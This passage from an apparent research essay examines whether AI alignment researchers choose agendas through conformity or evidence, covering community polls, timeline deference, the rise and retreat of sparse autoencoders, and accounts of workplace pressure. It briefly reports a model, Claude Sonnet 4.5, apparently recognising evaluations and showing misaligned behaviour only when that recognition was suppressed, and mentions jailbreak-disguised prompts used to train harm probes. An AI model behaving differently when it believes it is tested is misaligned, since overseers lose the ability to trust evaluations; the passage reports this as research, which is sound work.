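More recent polls show how much opinion can differ between groups with some claim to represent the field. Staff at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which studies how to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, kept meeting people with very different ideas of what the alignment community believed. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026 to vote on a first set of statements, including one on whether robust alignment requires intervening during a model's initial training.

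A second set followed on 30 July, in Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, about 96 per statement. This time, a panel of 14 researchers had already answered 14 of the statements in private. CaML converted the answers to a scale from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement.

The widest gap was over s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. On average, the panel leaned towards the view that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI was more important than work on existential risks (+1.2), while forum readers leaned the other way (−1.2). The panel had only 14 people and their answers varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from about −0.6 to +3.0.

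The choice of panel members probably explains much of this gap. One forum reader counted about five who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two others with a particular interest in suffering. CaML agreed that the panel was unusually focused on s-risks. The panel's results are therefore weak evidence about whether alignment researchers in general differ from the wider community.

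The groups also differed on interpretability, which matters more for the choice of agendas. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but the panel was almost evenly divided, with an average of +0.4. Some panel members said that it would depend on circumstances such as how much training pressure a model was under. The forum result does not establish hidden dissent from a popular agenda, because there is no reason to think that most of the voters work on interpretability. Someone who does could also agree with the statement and still find the tools useful for models that are not deceptive.

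Neither set of polls asked people to predict the community's answers, so neither can measure pluralistic ignorance. The polls also left a lot of room for interpretation. In a comment on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, one reader wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. Another changed an answer considerably after reading a clarification from the organisers, which an outside observer could have mistaken for conformity.

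Another survey from 2026 covered more senior people. In February, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Of these, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. When asked to choose up to three areas most in need of significantly more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research.

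A critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them essays by prominent community members supporting this priority, and then reported their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Comparing answers from before and after people read the essays would help to settle the dispute, though a change could still mean that the essays had persuaded them. The questions also concerned broad areas such as policy and security, so the survey does not show whether researchers privately prefer a different technical agenda.

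### Whose forecasts people borrow

Researchers who rely on each other's judgement can agree without any wish to fit in. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which forum users ranked the three people they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. Among the 91 respondents, the most common answers were themselves (meaning they relied on their own judgement) and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

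Timelines can affect which agenda researchers choose, since someone who expects AGI in three years has little reason to start a ten-year theory programme. If many people take their timelines from the same forecaster, they may all favour the same kind of work for a reason that none of them has checked. This is informational influence, so they would defend the choice sincerely even in an anonymous survey.

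The survey probably understates how much people defer. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to the most popular forecasters. One reader of the results wrote that the forecasts of Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, another well-known forecaster, had strongly affected their view even when they thought it was their own.

In a community that admires original thinking, social pressure may even make people exaggerate how independently they reached the common answer. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves, and suggested that those with their own views might have been keener to respond because having such views is considered cool.

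When people repeat someone else's forecast, listeners can also end up counting one person's opinion several times. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the survey, recommends saying whose view one is repeating. That would help prevent double counting, but it wouldn't help someone who privately disagrees with the forecaster and is reluctant to say so.

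### Anonymous and named answers

None of these surveys compares researchers' anonymous answers with answers given under their own names, which would test more directly for social pressure. AE Studio published only anonymised answers. The summit's organisers published answers only from people who consented, and those who refused may have held less popular views.

CaML's second polls come closest to testing whether people answer differently in private. The panel answered privately, while forum users who comment on a poll have their votes displayed beside their usernames. For example, CountZero's vote of 80% disagreement that s-risk research was on track appeared with a comment telling the organisers that none of them had any idea what they were doing. But the panel and the forum readers were different people with different interests, so a gap between their answers cannot show the effect of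 privacy.

One personal account suggests that the effect exists. In a comment on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a participant in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities, in case they made themselves or the community seem weird. They gave them anyway, in a survey they believed was anonymous. They had also noticed, after two conversations, that they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low chances of transformative AI within ten years.

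This resembles the version of Asch's experiment in which students conformed less when they wrote their answers down. But it is one person's memory, and it concerns a forecast. The worry about making the community look weird also suggests that the imagined critics were outsiders. Conforming to outsiders' expectations would not push researchers towards the agendas their colleagues favour.

A better test would randomly assign researchers to answer the same questions either anonymously or under their own names, visible to their colleagues. Suppose 45% would say anonymously that they'd rather work on a different agenda, but only 30% would say so under their own names. The survey would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In total, that is about two and a half times as many respondents as AE Studio had.

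## Whether alignment researchers' agenda choices follow colleagues or evidence

Researchers' reactions to poor results from a popular method may reveal more about conformity than their survey answers do. The best-documented recent case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that people can read. Within about three years, SAEs became a major part of interpretability research, did badly in several tests and lost the support of a leading team, though some researchers continued to support them.

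### How sparse autoencoders spread

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, because the model seems to store concepts as overlapping patterns. An SAE is a small neural network that approximates the list *x* as a sum of simpler patterns:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

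Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern learned in training, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training penalises both a poor match and the use of many patterns at once, so most of the *f*s are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise.

Bloom (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists an interim report from December 2022 and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* from October 2023 among the key texts on SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then named scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science as its two main goals, in an informal update whose format it took from Anthropic's team. Members of the DeepMind team also designed a new version of the SAE (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations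 with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

DeepMind's researchers clearly followed the other team's work closely, but that doesn't show that they wanted its approval. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives a different reason. The researchers had thought that sparse autoencoders might make any activation readable, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. It was reasonable to try a new method for that reason, and several teams could have decided to do so independently.

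The same post suggests why the bet took so long to check. Researchers mostly measured how closely an SAE reproduced the original activations for a given number of active features. Their scores improved, but nobody knew what score an SAE needed to be useful. The team feels it learned little about whether the bet was right in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Agents in the bandit model learn something about an arm's value every time they pull it, whereas these researchers collected many results that gave them little evidence about whether SAEs were useful. When results provide so little evidence, a field can stay with a poor method for a long time even if nobody cares what colleagues think.

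### Tests against simpler methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with older tools on the practical task of probing. A probe is a simple classifier that detects some property of a text from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe can use all the activations, while an SAE probe uses only a few SAE features. On average, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in every difficult condition tested. Simple methods could also do most of what SAEs had seemed especially good at, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset.

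According to the paper, negative results about SAEs had been surprisingly rare until then. Researchers may have kept failures to themselves, which would fit conformity, but they may also have run few tests that could reveal failures. The researchers who ran this one write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several times they found a promising result, but the SAEs' advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong alternative method.

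Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the DeepMind team ran a similar test in 2025 on a task with a clear safety use: detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up quirks of the training prompts.

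The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAEs did help the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, though Smith and colleagues think they could have found these without SAEs, given more time.

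They were also surprised by how well the linear probes worked. Linear probes take little compute and were already in common use, so a leading team had underestimated an alternative it could easily have tested earlier. This looks like the group in the bandit model that has thousands of results for A and hardly any for B. But the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests a different cause, a strong bias among interpretability researchers, the team included, towards techniques that are "exciting" and intellectually satisfying. If many people enter a field because they enjoy elaborate methods, they will neglect simple ones without any pressure from each other.

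### Who changed course, and when

After these tests, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Smith and colleagues explain that their own results would not have been enough to change their minds, and that they were also influenced by other groups' failures to beat simpler methods with SAEs at probing, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. Seven of the eight people who signed the announcement had also worked on the new SAE design. They moved away from a method in which they had invested their own time and reputations, while much of the field was still using it.

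This suggests that the pressure to conform was not so strong that no evidence could have changed the team's mind. But a leading team, like Princess Caroline, may influence others more than they influence it, so its freedom to leave an agenda is weak evidence that a doctoral student could do the same.

Some of the evidence also came from researchers connected to the DeepMind team. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the two lead researchers did their work in the MATS stream of Neel Nanda, who runs the team. The failures at unlearning and steering came from other projects, so DeepMind was not only hearing its own opinion repeated. Still, counting the negative papers would overstate how many independent groups had reached the same conclusion.

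In December 2025, the team went further and announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would work on problems with a clear link to safety, start with the simplest method, and judge progress by measurable tasks. It called on other researchers to do the same. Nanda made the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). That July, he had told the podcast host Wiblin in an interview that he had lost faith in full reverse-engineering.

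The main example was a problem at Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best pattern by comparing the activations for just two prompts, and SAEs did not find a better one. DeepMind's researchers say they would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of task easier.

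Anyone who left SAEs or full reverse-engineering after that announcement had both new evidence and a prominent example to follow. At least one researcher left before either was available. In a comment on the December post, he pointed to his essay from almost a year earlier explaining why he was leaving mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models. He had only a general sense that the ambitious programme was not working out, and had struggled to make the case concrete. His is only one case, but it shows that a researcher could leave openly before a leading team made it respectable.

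It is harder to tell how many followed. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, reports that its author had been encountering the pragmatic view more often. That is only an impression, and people may talk about a new approach without adopting it. Another commenter on the December post thanked Nanda, saying that most people "pivot quietly". If so, public announcements are a poor record of who moved and when.

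If researchers conform, we would expect a burst of departures soon after the announcement. Each departure makes it easier for others to leave, so someone who already doubted SAEs might wait until colleagues had left. But the announcement also contained arguments and examples, which could have changed minds by themselves. To help separate these explanations, we could compare researchers who had read the negative results months earlier and never acted on them with those who were seeing them for the first time. A burst of departures in the first group would more likely mean that they had been waiting for colleagues.

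### Researchers who stayed

Many people kept working on SAEs, and the method's record in 2026 is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs allowed more precise control over individual concepts when researchers used partial suppression. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported that SAEs were still widely used to steer models, and trained 90 of them to test whether more interpretable features also steer better.

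In the most interesting defence of SAEs, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results. They argue that SAEs may be a weak tool for acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind, but are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. By contrast, a researcher has to think of harmful intent before looking for it with a probe. DeepMind's team says much the same about the method's strengths, and announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its earlier public collection of SAEs, three weeks after calling for a change of direction. Researchers now disagree mainly about how much effort the method deserves.

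Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new SAE work in June and called SAEs a valuable tool. Later in the year, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveyed the debate critically, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a modified SAE on four text-classification tasks. The second paper compares SAE probes with probes on the full activations and on randomly chosen SAE features, which is the kind of check critics asked for in 2025. So some researchers responded to the bad news by testing the method differently.

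SAEs have kept producing results, both good and bad, unlike an abandoned arm in the bandit model. Some researchers who kept working on SAEs may have been conforming to the people around them, as in a network of two cliques joined by a single link. But the same division would appear if researchers stayed because they wanted to discover unknown concepts or already knew how to train SAEs.

### What counts of researchers can show

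*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into agendas and describes each one's methods, theory of change and staffing. Comparing editions of such a review could show an agenda growing or shrinking, but the categories can also change between editions. The 2025 edition lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, so a researcher who has used probes for years could enter a new category without changing her work. The names listed under that agenda include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the list is not a count of full-time staff.

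Labels also depend on what researchers call alignment. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that a colleague at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, as an alignment project because looking things up might make models more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. By Ngo's account, ChatGPT later inherited much of its code. Counting those researchers as product developers rather than alignment researchers would change any estimate of how much effort goes into each agenda.

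Even perfect counts of the researchers on each agenda would not show why they chose it. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 mentors work on interpretability, each takes one newcomer a year, and newcomers accept whatever place they are offered. Then 60% of newcomers will start in interpretability, though none of them cares about matching anyone. Shared evidence, a large grant or a wish to fit in could produce the same figure. Yearly counts would be more useful around a sudden event, such as a funder closing a programme or a team announcing a change of direction, because researchers' reactions would depend on why they had chosen their agenda.

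### Accounts of pressure and independence

Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gives the most detailed first-hand account of pressure. While writing his essay, he reread an old post that criticised the alignment community's attitude to AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI, and says he is horrified by how sycophantic he used to be.

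This sounds like normative conformity, but his downvote could not have won him anyone's approval, because LessWrong does not show readers who cast a vote. He says he feared a bad outcome for the community. He is also reconstructing his motive years later, after coming to see such fear as one of the field's main failings.

Another of Ngo's memories fits the models less well but may matter more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by leaving less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo says he flinched away from the thought that he should stop taking such claims at face value. He changed his mind when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of computing power.

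The pressure Ngo describes changed what he was willing to believe, unlike the pressure in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. An anonymous survey would not have detected this change, since he would have given the same answer in private. His colleagues would also have thought he sincerely agreed with them.

In a reply, a researcher at ACS, a group that studies agents made up of other agents, describes the disadvantages of working differently. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and continued with theory. He says the group had trouble keeping people and raising money, and that it might have grown and made its members better known if it had pursued the other ideas. He argues that rewards like these gradually lead people to believe that the rewarded work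 is harmless or helpful.

His account is more about funding and careers than about researchers matching their colleagues' choices. A grantmaker could have refused ACS because it doubted the theory, and people could have left for better pay. Nothing in his account suggests that their prospects depended on how many colleagues had chosen the same agenda.

Other researchers report a good deal of freedom. One who replied to Ngo says he could probably earn ten times as much improving AI capabilities but doesn't want to, because he wants to survive. He says he gets suspicious whenever he feels drawn towards prestige, which he thinks mostly rewards conformity. He evidently feels the pull and resists it, which makes him an agent with a low *k* in the model. DeepMind's researchers deny that they changed course to prove their usefulness to Google, and say they have a lot of autonomy. They also thank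 Rohin Shah, a senior colleague, for being right about many of their new views well before they were. So at least one researcher there openly held the minority view, and his colleagues eventually adopted it.

In these accounts, people who have left an organisation may exaggerate the pressure they felt there, and people who still work for one have reasons to understate it. The accounts also come from people willing to write about the subject in public. Someone too worried about colleagues' opinions to change agenda is unlikely to say so on a forum those colleagues read.

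Another commenter on DeepMind's announcement blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, the founder of Anthropic's interpretability team. In 2021, the commenter had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems. Many readers disagreed with the comment. Admiring Olah could make researchers want his approval, but it could also make them trust his judgement when they had little evidence of their own. That trust would be informational influence, and it would weaken once better evidence arrived.

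### The dispute over AI companies' influence

In 2026, several writers argued that AI companies had gained too much influence over safety research. *Have we already lost? Part 2: Reasons for doom* claims that Anthropic now takes a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the safety community does not really exist independently of it. In the discussion of *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, the post's author, who runs LessWrong, gives a similar figure for all the leading companies together. He thinks the companies' incentives strongly affect the field's general view of how hard alignment is.

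Neither writer gives a count, and weighting researchers by skill can change whether the companies have most of the talent. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers work at the companies. They are 30% of the people, but if each counts as three ordinary researchers, the companies have 56% of the talent. Someone who considers the companies' work most important will probably also consider their staff most skilled.

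One reader called the claim about Anthropic an exaggeration, since there are many other safety organisations. A second suggested that it was plausible for technical work but false for governance and policy. Another pointed out that many worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, and that companies publish some findings late or never, so an outsider has a harder job and may discover that somebody inside has already done it. Researchers could therefore join a company for its models, regardless of whether their friends work there. *Have we already lost?* does not call the concentration of researchers clearly bad, because a safety-minded company may need talent to get far enough ahead to take more care.

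*Do not conquer what you cannot defend* comes closer to describing conformity. It calls the field a loose movement that coordinates through "vibes" and whoever currently has the most prestige, and argues that this makes the field easy to capture. It favors either several existing disciplines, each with its own way of thinking about AI, or formal institutions such as membership and courts. A commenter doubted the diagnosis because outsiders have taken over many divided groups in the past.

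Ngo goes further, arguing that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic ended up advancing AI capabilities in the name of safety. His main evidence is that all three groups first built larger language models and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Some of them had defended language models as a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, so he considers their later use of reinforcement learning significant evidence of insincerity.

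Imitation could explain why three companies chose the same method, but his own history offers other explanations. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times as large, although the comparison may have favoured the small model because it had learned from the same people's judgements. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, expected the method to fail and changed his mind when it worked. Both were reacting to evidence about the method's usefulness, whether or not the safety arguments are sound.

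DeepMind's move towards language models also shows how people can bring information with them when they change jobs. The company paid language models little attention until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of its last public one, but he could not say so. His new colleagues had to judge by his arguments and his confidence. Anyone who followed his lead was treating his choice as evidence, and he did have real evidence for it.

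Shah disputes the idea that researchers at companies have stopped trying to solve the problem. In an exchange with Ngo beneath the Google DeepMind announcement, he complains that Ngo does not acknowledge how many people sincerely expect gradual improvements to reduce the risk a great deal. He thinks work such as AI control and monitoring models' written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo concedes that he should not have said everyone had "given up", but he still doubts that the people doing such work will reliably make things better, and he worries that constant attention to impact drives out curiosity. Both men may be sincere, in which case they disagree because they hold different prior beliefs.

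Recruitment can also make a company look conformist. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers favour gradual engineering work and 600 favour basic science. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second take jobs at AI companies, the companies will employ 240 who favour engineering and 120 who favour basic science. Two thirds of these hires will favour engineering, compared with 40% of the field, although nobody has changed their mind or hidden an opinion. A study of whether companies change people's views would have to survey the same researchers before they joined and again a few years later.

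### The evidence by observation

None of this evidence isolates the effect of conformity, and no study of alignment researchers appears to do so. The table compares each observation with what would be expected if researchers wanted to match their colleagues.

| Observation | What conformity predicts | Rival causes that predict the same | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several teams took up SAEs after 2023 | People join a method once respected colleagues use it | Information cascade; shared promising evidence; a taste for elaborate methods | Private rankings of methods from that time |
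| DeepMind's team cut back SAE work in 2025, after its own and others' tests | Under strong pressure, the team stays while others do | None needed, since the team moved against common practice | Whether junior researchers could do the same |
| One critic met the pragmatic view more often after the team's announcement | People move once a prominent team has | New evidence and arguments; information cascade | Whether those who already knew the evidence waited for the announcement |
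| Others continued with SAEs in 2026 | People stay with the method of their closest colleagues | Different prior beliefs or goals; distrust of the critics; existing skills and funding | Whether people keep using SAEs after moving to a team that does not |
| Ngo downvoted criticism and avoided doubting his employer | People support the view of those around them | Fear of real consequences; career incentives | Comparing named and anonymous answers from current staff |
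| ACS struggled to keep staff and raise money | Unusual work costs approval | Funders' doubts about the agenda; better pay elsewhere | Whether researchers with secure funding also leave |
| Many safety researchers work at AI companies, often on similar problems | Staff adopt the agenda around them | Access to models; salaries; employers' decisions; recruitment of like-minded people | Tracking views before and after joining; giving outsiders equal access |

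Only the second row is evidence against conformity, and it rules out only pressure strong enough to stop a leading team from changing its agenda. Weaker pressure could still have delayed the team's decision or kept less secure researchers from making the same one.

A funder could test for such pressure. It could ask junior researchers to rank several projects, promise to fund each one's first choice, and tell a randomly chosen half that their mentors would see the rankings. Skills, evidence and funding would be the same on average in both groups, so if the researchers in that half chose their mentors' agendas more often, visibility would be the cause. The experiment would not show whether they wanted their mentors' approval for its own sake or needed a good reference.
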